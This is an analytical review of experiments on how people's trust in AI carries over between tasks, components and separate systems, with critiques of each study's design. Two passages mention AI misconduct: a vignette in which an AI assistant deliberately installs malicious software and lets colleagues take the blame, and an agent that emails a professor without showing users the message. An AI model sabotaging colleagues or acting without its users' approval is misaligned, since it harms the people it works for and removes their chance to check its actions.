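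Ratings of overall trust also fell between the first and second phases, from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. People rated the AI as a whole, so these ratings can't show how much of the drop concerned unfamiliar pictures. The evidence that the effect of mistakes spread from one kind of picture to the other comes from people's agreement with the AI.

This is roughly the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia, a popular idea about newspapers that Nielsen applies to AI in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*. The idea is that readers notice the errors in stories about subjects they know, then turn the page and believe the rest. Participants in the picture experiment did remember, at least for the few seconds before the next picture.

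### Why people judge by what they can check

A person who has never seen a markhor can't tell whether the AI is right when it calls something a markhor. Her only evidence about the AI's accuracy comes from the familiar pictures, so she should use it if she thinks the AI's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures is linked. The two were linked in this experiment, because the AI became worse and then better at naming pictures in general.

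With real systems, accuracy on one kind of question may be a poor guide to accuracy on another. Suppose an AI names 95 per cent of common animals correctly but only 60 per cent of rare ones, because it has learned from far fewer photographs of the rare ones. A user who checks it on cats and horses will trust it too much on rare animals such as markhors. This error is probably common, because the questions people can check tend to be ones they find easy, and AI systems usually do somewhat better on those too. People can also trust an AI too little. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may reject its translation from Finnish, even if the translation is excellent.

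People can avoid part of this problem by carrying over a change in their estimate rather than the estimate itself, as the rational user described earlier does. Pareek and colleagues suggest that designers let people try a system on familiar items where it is about as accurate as it is on unfamiliar ones. But to choose such items, designers have to know how accurate the AI is on both.

Checking an AI's answers is also less reliable without feedback, because people can only compare them with their own. Lu and Yin (2021) separated agreement from accuracy in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from one of three models. Most people felt sure about the first 20 predictions. All three models got 70 per cent of these right, but one matched the majority's answer 40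 per cent of the time, another 70 per cent and the third 100 per cent.

Participants then made ten predictions that most people found uncertain, and all three models gave the same advice. People whose model had always matched the majority followed that advice more than people whose model had matched it least, even when the advice was wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate, although it wasn't. Lu and Yin warn that people may therefore rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

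In another experiment with 466 people, the researchers announced the model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions before the last ten began. Reliance then depended mostly on the announced accuracy, and past agreement no longer had a clear effect. By contrast, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that agreement affected people's stated trust in advisers even when they got feedback. Without feedback, their trust followed agreement and not accuracy.

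The importance of agreement may explain a result that seems to contradict the picture experiment. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 128 students discussed four questions with an AI, then a fifth that they were unsure about. Nobody told them the right answers. An AI that had been right four times persuaded 90 per cent of the students on the fifth question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89 per cent. The students apparently carried nothing over from the first four questions, although they had felt very sure of their own answers to them.

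But the researchers had chosen those four questions so that each student was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. The accurate AI agreed with the student on the two she had right, and the inaccurate one agreed with her on the two she had wrong. With either AI, she saw two agreements and two disagreements, so their records looked much alike to her. With triangles and rectangles, people's own answers were almost always right, so an AI that disagreed with them was almost always wrong.

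Most everyday checking probably falls between these cases. If the user with the grammar task firmly believes that "between you and I" is correct, she will count the AI's correction as a mistake. She may then expect worse advice from it about Lisbon, even though the correction was right.

### Being told that the model has been updated

Before the third phase of the picture experiment, most participants saw one of four messages from the AI, and the rest saw none. In every message, the AI began by saying that the participant seemed to have been mistrusting its recent assessments, and ended by saying it hoped they would trust it again. In between, depending on the version, it apologised, denied having made mistakes, promised to do better, or explained that its performance depended on its machine learning model, which "has just been updated". During the third phase, the AI was 80 per cent accurate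 for all participants.

The table compares people's trust at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7, with that of the group that received no message. The comparison adjusts for how much each person had trusted the AI before. The figures for the apology, promise and denial combine differences that the paper reports separately.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
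| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update message did significantly better than the promise, the denial and no message at all, for both shapes and animals. Pareek and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the update and the apology. Only 30 people per task read each message, but the four messages ranked in the same order for shapes and animals, which makes the ranking more credible.

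Without a message, the AI's improvement restored only part of the trust it had lost in the second phase. With the update message, trust ended above its first-phase level. The AI was as accurate after improving as it had been in the first phase, so a person who discarded everything she had learned before the update and judged the new model only by its own answers should end up trusting it about as much as she had trusted the old one after the first phase. The update group seems to have discarded the bad record and added a little extra trust, perhaps because people expect a new version to be better. The paper doesn't test whether this extra trust is more than chance.

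One interpretation is that people will give up an old belief about an AI if they hear that the underlying system has changed. This would be rational, since the old model's mistakes are weaker evidence about its replacement. A promise to do better gives them no such reason, because the same model is still answering. Several participants doubted that an AI could keep a promise, and one assumed it had already been doing its best.

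However, the message also gave an explanation for the mistakes, which could have restored trust by itself. One participant said the update made them less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. The update group also waited six seconds during the supposed update, which may have made the message more convincing. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell some people that the old model had been faulty but was still running.

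People rated their trust only after the third phase, so the message may have raised it at once or made them give more weight to the right answers that followed. Some participants said the message alone persuaded them, while others said they also needed to see the AI do better. The paper doesn't report whether readers of the update message accepted more of the AI's names for unfamiliar pictures, so the evidence concerns stated trust and not what people did.

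If an update makes people reset their beliefs, it should also lower their trust after a *good* record, because the new model has no record yet. Nobody in this experiment heard about an update after a run of right answers. Users of commercial chatbots often do, and they may well keep their good opinion of the old version. If so, people would be treating the update message more as an excuse for past mistakes than as a reason to reset.

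## Whether beliefs spread to other components and other AI systems

People who gave up their low opinion of an AI after hearing of a model update evidently saw the old and new models as partly separate, even though they were still talking to the same assistant. Such distinctions affect how widely people generalize from a failure. After an AI makes seven grammar mistakes, a user might think less of its grammar checking, of the assistant as a whole, or of every AI.

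Researchers who study machines with several automated parts distinguish two ways of responding to a fault. *Component-specific trust* means judging each component by its own record. *System-wide trust* means treating several components as one unit, so that the failure of one lowers trust in all. Most responses probably fall between these extremes, but researchers don't usually label them that way. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any spread from one component to another as system-wide trust. The size of the effect is more informative than the label, because even a small loss of trust in a working component counts as system-wide trust, while an experiment too small to detect that loss will seem to show component-specific trust.

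### A pump, its display and a valve

The best-known evidence for component-specific trust comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had operators run the plant and choose whether to control its pump by hand or leave it on automatic. When operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the plant or in other systems.

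FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's work, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, as failed. But the failure has little to do with the spread of distrust. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes what appears to be the same replication. Muir and Moray had found that trust at first depended mainly on faith that the machine would cope with future situations. In the replication, trust depended mainly on how far people could count on the pump to do its job, from the first session to the last.

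Lee couldn't test whether distrust spread between components, because participants rated only the pump. The original experiments also asked about a three-way valve, which sorted the milk by temperature, but Lee left it out because Muir and Moray had found no significant effect there. The valve is probably the independent component to which distrust didn't spread. Lee describes the replication's 12 students as an enlarged sample, so the original had fewer than 12 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

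The replication offers some evidence on whether beliefs spread between the pump's display and its control. Each student completed at least eight training sessions and then ran nine versions of the plant, which combined three kinds of pump with three kinds of display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10 per cent too much, or a randomly wrong amount, and its display was accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. Three students let the plant crash, which left nine students for the analysis. Averaged over the three kinds of pump, a randomly wrong display lowered trust in the display by about 4 points out of 100 and trust in the pump's control by about 7, but neither change was statistically significant.

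Even a reliable effect of this kind would be hard to interpret, because operators knew what the pump was doing largely from its display. A working pump with an erratic display could look like an erratic pump. An operator who lowered both ratings might have been unsure whether the pump or the display was at fault, rather than generalising from one function to the other.

### Gauges that people judge together

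Experiments with aircraft gauges gave the opposite result. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009), students flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100, 85 or 75 per cent of the time. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), an unreliable aid lowered trust in the perfect one beside it.

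One bad aid out of two is half the system, so later experiments used more aids. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70 or 100 per cent of the time. It measured how often people agreed with each aid, and again found largely system-wide trust. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and seven that were always right. The one bad aid still made people depend less on the other seven. This effect was larger when the bad aid gave false alarms than when it missed real faults, perhaps because false alarms are harder to overlook.

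Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, briefly mention a four-gauge experiment in which people held one aid's failures against the others, even though they had been given accurate, detailed information about how reliable each aid was. Someone who knows that an aid is always right can learn nothing about it from another aid's failures, so those failures should not change her trust in it. Unless the participants disbelieved what the researchers told them, they were generalising too much.

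### Why the plant and the gauges gave different results

Training may explain part of the difference. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies of trust in several components ran for more than one day, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. Two of them used a pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Most participants in the other studies were students with less than an hour's experience of the system. With more practice, people see more of how each component performs and have less need to judge it by the others.

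Participants in the first four-gauge experiment still judged the aids together, even though the flying task had been dropped, according to Winter and colleagues. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the workload of flying an aircraft while watching gauges keeps people from tracking which aid made which mistake.

The displays also differed. A pump and a valve do different jobs, while gauge aids all do the same job on similar dials. Looking different doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from generalising. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the participants worked with four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. These participants generalised from a bad drone to the good ones, as did those whose drones looked alike. All the drones had the job of identifying targets, so people may have reasonably regarded them as four copies of one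 product. This would fit the experiments with robots, in which trust changed more for tasks of the same kind.

None of these experiments varied the training, the workload and the type of component independently, so how much each one matters is a guess. Small samples may also explain some of the disagreement, since the finding of no spread in the pasteurisation plant comes from so few people.

### Passengers and drivers

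Passengers may generalise too. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight on which the oxygen masks drop by mistake and the pilot explains that there is no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen, from −3 to +3. A control group imagined the flight without the mishap. Trust was lower after the mishap, in most cases by nearly as much for the other devices as for the masks.

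Rice and colleagues repeated this with 94 Americans, and gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. In both experiments, average trust in the five devices was much lower after a failure. They take this as evidence of system-wide trust, but the average includes the failed device, so it would fall even if trust in the other four stayed the same. The published statistics also show that the loss differed a good deal between devices. A rough calculation from them suggests that the other four lost a fifth to a quarter as much trust as the failed one. (This assumes that their losses were about equal and that a person's ratings of different devices correlate at 0.4 to 0.5.)

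The researchers also looked for characteristics that predict who generalises most. Of the dozen or so they examined, only strong negative feelings about failing automation predicted a greater loss of trust in the sound devices. They had no ratings from before the failure, so they calculated each person's "loss" by subtracting that person's rating from the control group's average. Someone who had little trust in devices to begin with would therefore appear to have lost trust.

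Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical for passengers to connect the masks with the other devices. But the same airline maintains all of them, so a passenger might sensibly wonder what else it has neglected. That argument is stronger for the landing gear than for the video screen. It is weaker for a chatbot, where the common cause would have to be something like the quality of the underlying model.

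### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether separate voices help people judge components separately. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. The students could move a slider for each room or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four, each with its own name, voice and room. All the lights worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the automation got the living room wrong 40 per cent of the time and the other rooms right every time. After each stage, the students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100.

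| Room | One voice: trust before and after the failures | Four voices: trust before and after the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (failing) | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
| Bedroom | 45, then 68 | 46, then 42 |
| Kitchen | 46, then 65 | 45, then 43 |
| Dining room | 46, then 63 | 44, then 41 |

Trust in the living-room automation fell in both groups. Trust in the other rooms' automation didn't change significantly with four voices, but it rose by an average of 19 points with one voice. Lopez and colleagues conclude that a single voice may encourage system-wide trust, because one component's failure changed trust in all of them, and that separate voices may encourage component-specific trust.

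The direction of the change makes this conclusion doubtful. If people trusted the system as a whole, a failure in the living room should lower their trust in the kitchen. But the one-voice group distinguished more sharply between good and bad rooms. By the end, their trust in the perfect rooms was 44 points higher than their trust in the living room, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group.

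Ordinary learning could explain the rise. After 12 perfect rounds, students still rated every room below 50, so their trust could keep growing over the next 48. Lopez and colleagues consider this explanation but object that trust in the other rooms changed while their reliability stayed the same. But a longer perfect record is new evidence even if the underlying reliability is constant. If learning does explain the rise, what needs explaining is why the four-voice group's trust in the perfect rooms didn't grow at all. The failing assistant may have held back their trust in the other three, which would mean that beliefs spread despite the separate voices meant to prevent it. A group whose living room never failed would have shown how much trust normally grows over 60 rounds.

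Another possibility is contrast, where a reliable aid seems more trustworthy next to an unreliable one. Lopez and colleagues cite Ross (2008) for such cases. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross found that an aid's reliability biased how people judged the aid working alongside it, and that the direction of this bias depended on what kind of agents the aids were. Students with a single assistant may have made a similar contrast between the one room it managed badly and the others it managed well.

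The number of voices made no significant difference to how students used the automation. Taken together, the two groups used it less in the living room after the failures and more elsewhere. Lopez and colleagues infer that different amounts of experience with the assistants didn't cause the difference in the two groups' trust. The averages make this less certain, because in the perfect rooms the one-voice group's use of the automation rose from 34 to 51 per cent of rounds, while the four-voice group's stayed at about 35 per cent. An assistant spoke only when a student had given it the job, so during the second stage the one-voice group heard about 24 reports of success per perfect room and the four-voice group about 17. That gap could be due to chance, but it could also have contributed to the difference in trust.

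A chat assistant is more like the house with one voice, since it edits letters and plans holidays under one name and in one text box. If a single voice encouraged system-wide trust, a bad experience with its grammar edits would lower the user's trust in its holiday plans. The experiment gives little support for this. Students with one assistant distrusted it with the living room but still trusted it with the kitchen.

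However, the students had seen the assistant work in both rooms, whereas the user in the Lisbon example has never seen the AI plan a trip and has only her general impression to go on. A closer test would add a fifth room after the failures and ask the students how well they expected the assistant to do there. It would also need tasks that differ by more than which room's lights are dimmed.

### From one AI to another

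Several researchers have asked whether one AI's failures lower people's opinion of unrelated AIs. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) address this most directly in *One Bad Apple*, which describes a survey-based experiment on whether people who see one algorithm perform poorly become averse to unrelated ones. They propose that this happens because people lose confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues cite the paper as showing this effect. But it is a short conference paper whose abstract gives aims and a design and no results, so the citation alone is not good evidence that the effect exists.

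*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, 205 people read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. The first group then rated from 1 to 7 how likely a different algorithm was to make such mistakes in Kentucky, and the second group rated a different person. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. In the other studies, the gap was mostly between half a point and one point. Longoni and colleagues call this tendency to generalize more from an algorithm's mistakes *algorithmic transference*, and attribute it to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans.

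Nobody in these studies rated Kentucky's algorithm without first reading about a failure, which is an important gap in the comparison. People may think algorithms get benefits wrong more often than clerks do, whatever happened in Arkansas. In some of the studies, everyone was told that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations were inaccurate. This should have made expectations for algorithms and clerks more similar, but may not have made them equal.

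An experiment with 403 people gives better evidence that people generalised from the failure itself. Some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.3 to 4.6, close to the 4.5 that people gave a second human after a similar message. A general dislike of algorithms would probably have persisted despite the message. However, the message was more or less an instruction not to generalise, so the result shows that people can treat algorithms separately, but not that they would do so unprompted.

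Knowing more about AI didn't seem to reduce the gap. The gap didn't vary with people's scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms, and it also appeared in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology. It disappeared when a person made the final decision, because people then expected fewer errors from a second algorithm. But a human check should catch some errors anyway, so this doesn't show that people generalised less.

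### Whether people generalise more about AIs than about humans

*The AI Double Standard* compared how people morally judge AIs and humans. Participants read about an assistant, either an AI or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, and whose colleagues got the blame. Control groups read a version with no wrongdoing, in which the assistant installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in various ways, and how likely others of its kind were.

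In the first study, about 720 people rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated all AIs and all humans. The table gives the difference in average ratings between people who read about the sabotage and those who read the control version.

| Assistant in the story | Difference for the assistant | Group rated | Difference for the group | Share that spread |
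|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI called Ezal | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human called Ezal | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first study, beliefs about one chatbot did not spread to chatbots in general significantly more than beliefs about one human assistant spread to human assistants in general. In the second, one AI's sabotage made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's sabotage did not change their view of humanity. The title's "double standard" refers to this difference. Participants rated both AIs and humans, and the result remained after the researchers accounted for a generally gloomy mood, so mood doesn't explain it.

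The shares in the last column suggest that the first study wasn't so different from the second. In the first study, the human assistant's own reputation suffered more than the chatbot's, but a smaller share of the damage spread to other human assistants. The share was about twice as large for AIs as for humans in that study and far larger in the second, though these shares are rough because each divides one uncertain difference by another.

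*The AI Double Standard* offers much the same explanation as Longoni and colleagues: people tend to see groups they don't belong to, such as AIs, as uniform. But a rational user could show the same pattern without this bias. She has known hundreds of people, so she learns almost nothing about humanity from one more saboteur. She has known few AIs and has only a vague idea of what they are like as a group, so one bad AI is real evidence about the rest. If this is the reason, the difference between AIs and humans should shrink as people gain experience with many different AIs. Researchers could test this by comparing people who use several AI systems every day with people who rarely use any. The gap among technology workers counts slightly against the idea, though someone can work in computing without ever having used an algorithm that calculates benefits.

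People are sometimes harder on humans than on machines. In Ross's experiments, participants searched a building with the help of two teammates they believed were humans or robots. They were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. This result concerns only the teammate that made the error, not other humans or robots.

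Moral judgements may also spread more widely than beliefs about accuracy. An AI that sabotages its colleagues raises doubts about AIs' intentions that could apply to any task, while a misplaced comma does not. The benefits studies deal with something closer to accuracy, but both algorithms in them did the same job, so they can't show whether an AI's error at one task lowers people's expectations of another AI at a different task.

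How far a chatbot user should extend beliefs about one system to another depends on what the two systems share. Longoni and colleagues think the algorithms of different government agencies are unlikely to be much alike, because separate contractors or the agencies themselves build them. But two chatbots with different names may run on the same model, in which case one chatbot's grammar mistakes are almost as informative about the other as about itself. If they run on different models, the mistakes should count for less as evidence about the other chatbot. Users often can't tell which is the case, because a chatbot's name needn't reveal its model.

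## Effects on delegation and attempts to correct them

Carryover matters in practice mainly if it changes how people use an AI. A user who expects less of an AI after its grammar mistakes may still let it plan her trip, perhaps because she has no time to plan it herself. The few experiments that directly measured use suggest that an AI's record on one task can change how often people rely on it for another. The effect is usually modest, and in one experiment errors on one task made people use the AI more for the other.

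### How belief and self-confidence predict delegation

People in the three-task experiment either answered each item themselves or delegated it to the AI. Biswas and colleagues used logistic regression to predict this choice from the accuracy belief each person had reported just before it. Logistic regression works with odds. For example, someone who delegates 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3 to 1.

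The coefficient on belief was 1.82 in log-odds across the full scale from 0 to 100. The odds of delegating were therefore about 6.2 times as high (e^1.82) for a person certain the AI would be right as for a person certain it would be wrong. Few people's beliefs differ that much, so the table also gives the effect of a 10-point difference.

| Predictor | Log-odds over the full scale | Odds multiplied by, for 10 points |
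|---|---|---|
| Belief, all tasks | 1.82 | 1.20 |
| Belief, grammar | 2.10 | 1.23 |
| Belief, travel | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Belief, photographs | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Belief, with self-confidence held constant | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Self-confidence, with belief held constant | −1.54 | 0.86 |

People's beliefs about the AI mattered least to delegation for the photograph questions. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since people already delegated many of these questions. But a ceiling limits percentages, not log-odds, so it doesn't by itself explain the smaller coefficient. People may have delegated photograph questions because they didn't know the answers, whatever they thought of the AI. At the same level of belief, their odds of delegating were about three times as high for photographs as for grammar.

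Greater self-confidence reduced delegation. A 10-point rise in a person's confidence in her own answers offset about an 8-point rise in her belief about the AI. (According to the paper's introduction, self-confidence did not matter once beliefs were controlled for, but according to its tables and abstract, it did.) On the first item of each task, where carryover should matter most, self-confidence had no clear effect, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

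None of this tests whether carryover changes delegation. The researchers' hypothesis was about beliefs from the previous task, but their analysis used the belief reported just before each item, which by then was mostly about the current task.

### From earlier accuracy to delegation

Combining two of the published estimates gives a rough answer. People who had just watched the AI do its best task rather than its worst gave a next prior about 5.3 points higher. Multiplying this by the coefficient on belief gives the effect on delegation:

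- 0.053 × 1.82 = 0.096 in log-odds
- e^0.096 = 1.10

So people who had just watched the AI do well would have about 1.1 times the odds of delegating the first item of the next task. If the others delegated that item half the time, this group would delegate it about 52 per cent of the time. Counting only the margin of error on the 5.3 points, the odds ratio could range from 1.05 to 1.16. If the effect of a first task on a second is really 10 points, which is possible, the odds would be 1.2 times as high.

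The difference should also shrink as people see the AI work on the new task. If their prior counts as much as ten trials, the 5-point difference would halve after ten answers. Over the whole task, every six people who had seen the good record would together delegate about one extra item. The difference would last longer if people updated conservatively.

This calculation treats the belief coefficient as a causal effect, but it is a correlation. People who think highly of an AI may delegate for other reasons too. People with more dispositional trust, for instance, delegated more even when their beliefs were the same. On the other hand, people report their beliefs imprecisely, which makes the coefficient too small.

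The calculation also assumes that the earlier task affects delegation only through beliefs about the AI. A person who has just struggled with grammar may trust both herself and the AI less. A fall of about 7 points in her self-confidence would cancel the effect.

A direct test would avoid these assumptions. Researchers could check whether people who did the travel task second delegated its first item more often after grammar or after photographs. Biswas and colleagues collected the data for this but don't report the comparison.

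### Two crops and one AI

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the effect on delegation directly. They tested *choice independence*, the principle that a person's use of an AI for one task should not depend on its record in an unrelated one. It comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which holds that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after the same third gamble is mixed into both.

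Erlei and colleagues recognise that the principle applies to an AI only if its record on the second task gives no information about the first. A user who has never seen the AI plan a trip can rationally violate the principle. In this experiment, though, people saw plenty of the AI's work on both tasks, so they had much less reason to judge one by the other.

The 611 participants played a farmer who had to predict how much water two invented crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. The instructions included a hint for the easy crop, which was to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature, but none for the hard crop. Everyone studied 20 past rounds, with the AI's predictions and errors for each crop, and then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In ten paid rounds without feedback, they made both predictions themselves and then chose, separately for each crop,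 whether to use the AI's prediction instead, without seeing it.

One AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. Another was just as good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one, and a third did the reverse. The researchers tested each AI in two environments, one where the crops' needs varied randomly by a little in every round and one where they varied by a lot in about one round in five. Each of the six groups had about 100 people.

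| Crop | Random variation | Delegated when the AI was accurate on both crops | Delegated when the AI was inaccurate on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, one round in five | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, one round in five | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop lowered delegation of the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both environments. The evidence is weaker for the second environment, where, after correction for multiple comparisons, the drop was significant only in regressions that controlled for numeracy and attitudes to risk. The same errors lowered delegation of the hard crop by about 40 points, according to a rough calculation from the paper's figures. The drop for the easy crop, on which the AI was still excellent, was therefore about a quarter as large.

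Errors on the easy crop did not have the same effect on delegation for the hard one. Delegation fell by 5 points in one environment, which could easily be chance, and rose by 11 in the other, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Participants in the second environment rated the AI as less reliable overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, so they may have been contrasting its records on the two crops. A low overall trust score therefore doesn't rule out more delegation on a particular task.

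Self-confidence may help explain why the results differed between the two crops. For the easy crop, 5 per cent of participants had no confidence in their own predictions, compared with 25 per cent for the hard one. People who can manage a task themselves have an alternative to the AI, so a small doubt about the AI may be enough to change their choice.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that carryover always works through beliefs about accuracy. In the environment with occasional large variation, errors on the hard crop didn't significantly change people's confidence in the AI's easy-crop predictions or their estimates of its accuracy, but people still delegated less. Their beliefs may have changed too little for the final questionnaire to detect. They may also have become less willing to use an AI they had seen fail, whatever they thought of its accuracy on the easy crop.

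Even when the AI was as good as possible at both crops, people delegated only about half of their easy predictions, although nearly everyone would have done better by delegating all of them. A general reluctance to use the AI therefore hurt their performance more than carryover did.

The two crops were also much more alike than grammar and travel, and people made both choices at the same time. Some may have judged how good the AI was at predicting water needs overall.

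### Writing in two languages

In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) looked for carryover in more natural work. They asked 32 bilingual writers to each write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Half started with English and half with Spanish. The writers had an assistant built on a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model that follows instructions better in English than in Spanish. The assistant's most popular feature drafted new text on request. Writers could edit or discard the drafts, so the experiment measured consultation rather than delegation.

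For the English advertisement, the 16 writers who had begun with Spanish used the drafting feature 10 times in total, while the 16 who had begun with English used it 28 times. The English-first group's finished English texts were also 14.7 per cent more similar to what the AI had written. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a worse experience in Spanish made writers less willing to use the English assistant.

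But the writers who began with English used the feature more in both languages than those who began with Spanish. People may have carried over a good or bad first impression, or, by chance, more of the people who like such tools may have begun with English. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.04 for English and 0.017 for Spanish), but both results come from the same 32 people, so the second does little to confirm the first. With so few uses in total, a handful of keen writers could account for much of the gap. Asking the writers beforehand how often they used AI for writing would have helped to separate these explanations.

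The researchers also tested whether using the AI less made the advertisements worse. They gave 720 people £1.50 each to divide between themselves and the charity after reading a text about it. Donations were much the same whichever language the writers had begun with. This is only weak evidence that carryover does no harm, because the advertisements raised no more money than the charity's own mission statement, so the wording may have had little effect on donations whoever wrote it.

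### One agent and five everyday tasks

Pochampally and colleagues studied 20 students using OpenClaw and concluded that people set their trust separately for each task, which seems to contradict these experiments. The students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5, against 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks). They also wanted it to ask permission before sending the email (4.65 on average) more than before doing any other task (2.85 at most).

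The main reason appears to be that the agent sent the email without showing it to the students, a concern all 20 mentioned. High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, students rated their trust at 3.80 and their wish to give permission at only 2.40, because they could still check the file themselves. They also rated the email the least successful task, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so its quality may have contributed.

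Everyone did the tasks in the same order. Average trust was 3.90 for finding a payment deadline, 3.10 for the email that followed, and 3.95 for comparing internship offers after that. The return to 3.95 could reflect a reset, but without a second group whose agent asked before sending the email, nobody knows how much the students would have trusted the comparison if the email had gone well. If the average would have been 4.3, they carried over a good deal of distrust.

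The students' complaint also gave them little reason to expect the agent to compare internships less well, because an agent that sends emails without permission may still be good at comparing salaries. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about an agent's competence may carry over to a new task, while people's wishes about its autonomy depend on the task. For example, grammar mistakes could lower a user's opinion of an AI's emails and travel plans equally, but she might still insist on approving only the emails.

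*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a larger survey with the same limit, asked 289 adults in the United States about 45 situations at home and at work. Their willingness to let AI agents take over varied substantially between areas of life. They wanted less automation where they feared losing personal fulfilment, and more where they had already used AI for the same task. The last result could mean that people learn about an AI task by task, or just that they try AI first on the tasks they most want to get rid of.

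### Remedies that nobody has tested

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop people from judging an AI on one task by its record on another. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing how reliable the AI is at each kind of task, separating different kinds of work in the interface, and starting each task with a few warm-up examples. In their earlier paper on bilingual writers, they suggest warning users when the AI's performance may change. They tested none of these ideas. Pochampally and colleagues propose previews and separate permissions for different actions, but they have only sketched such an interface, and it would address what an agent may do without asking rather than how accurate people think it is.

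A trustworthy accuracy figure for the new task would make the old record almost irrelevant. If the user knows that the AI gets 60 per cent of travel plans right, she learns very little more from its grammar mistakes. A separate screen for travel gives her no such information, so it can only discourage her from generalising. The results of the smart-home experiment that gave each room its own voice provide little reason to think this would work.

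A few warm-up examples provide some evidence, but not much. If the user's prior counts as much as ten trials, three examples would reduce a carried-over difference of 5.3 points only to 4.1 points. The examples would also have to be representative, and a company may prefer to show its AI's best work.

### What related tests found

The crop experiment comes close to testing a separate accuracy display for each task. During practice, participants could open graphs of the AI's errors on each crop whenever they liked. Errors on the hard crop still lowered delegation of the easy one. The graphs may have reduced carryover, but every group had access to them, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

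Another way to improve delegation is to teach people where an AI fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why earlier attempts had disappointed. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels and confirmed that a language model often failed on some sizeable groups, which meant there were patterns to teach. In a user study, teaching these patterns helped people anticipate the model's errors, but it did not make people and AI more accurate together. Stringham and colleagues propose judging such teaching by whether people can anticipate errors. That is a sensible measure of belief, but the result suggests that more accurate beliefs don't automatically lead to better decisions about when to rely on an AI.

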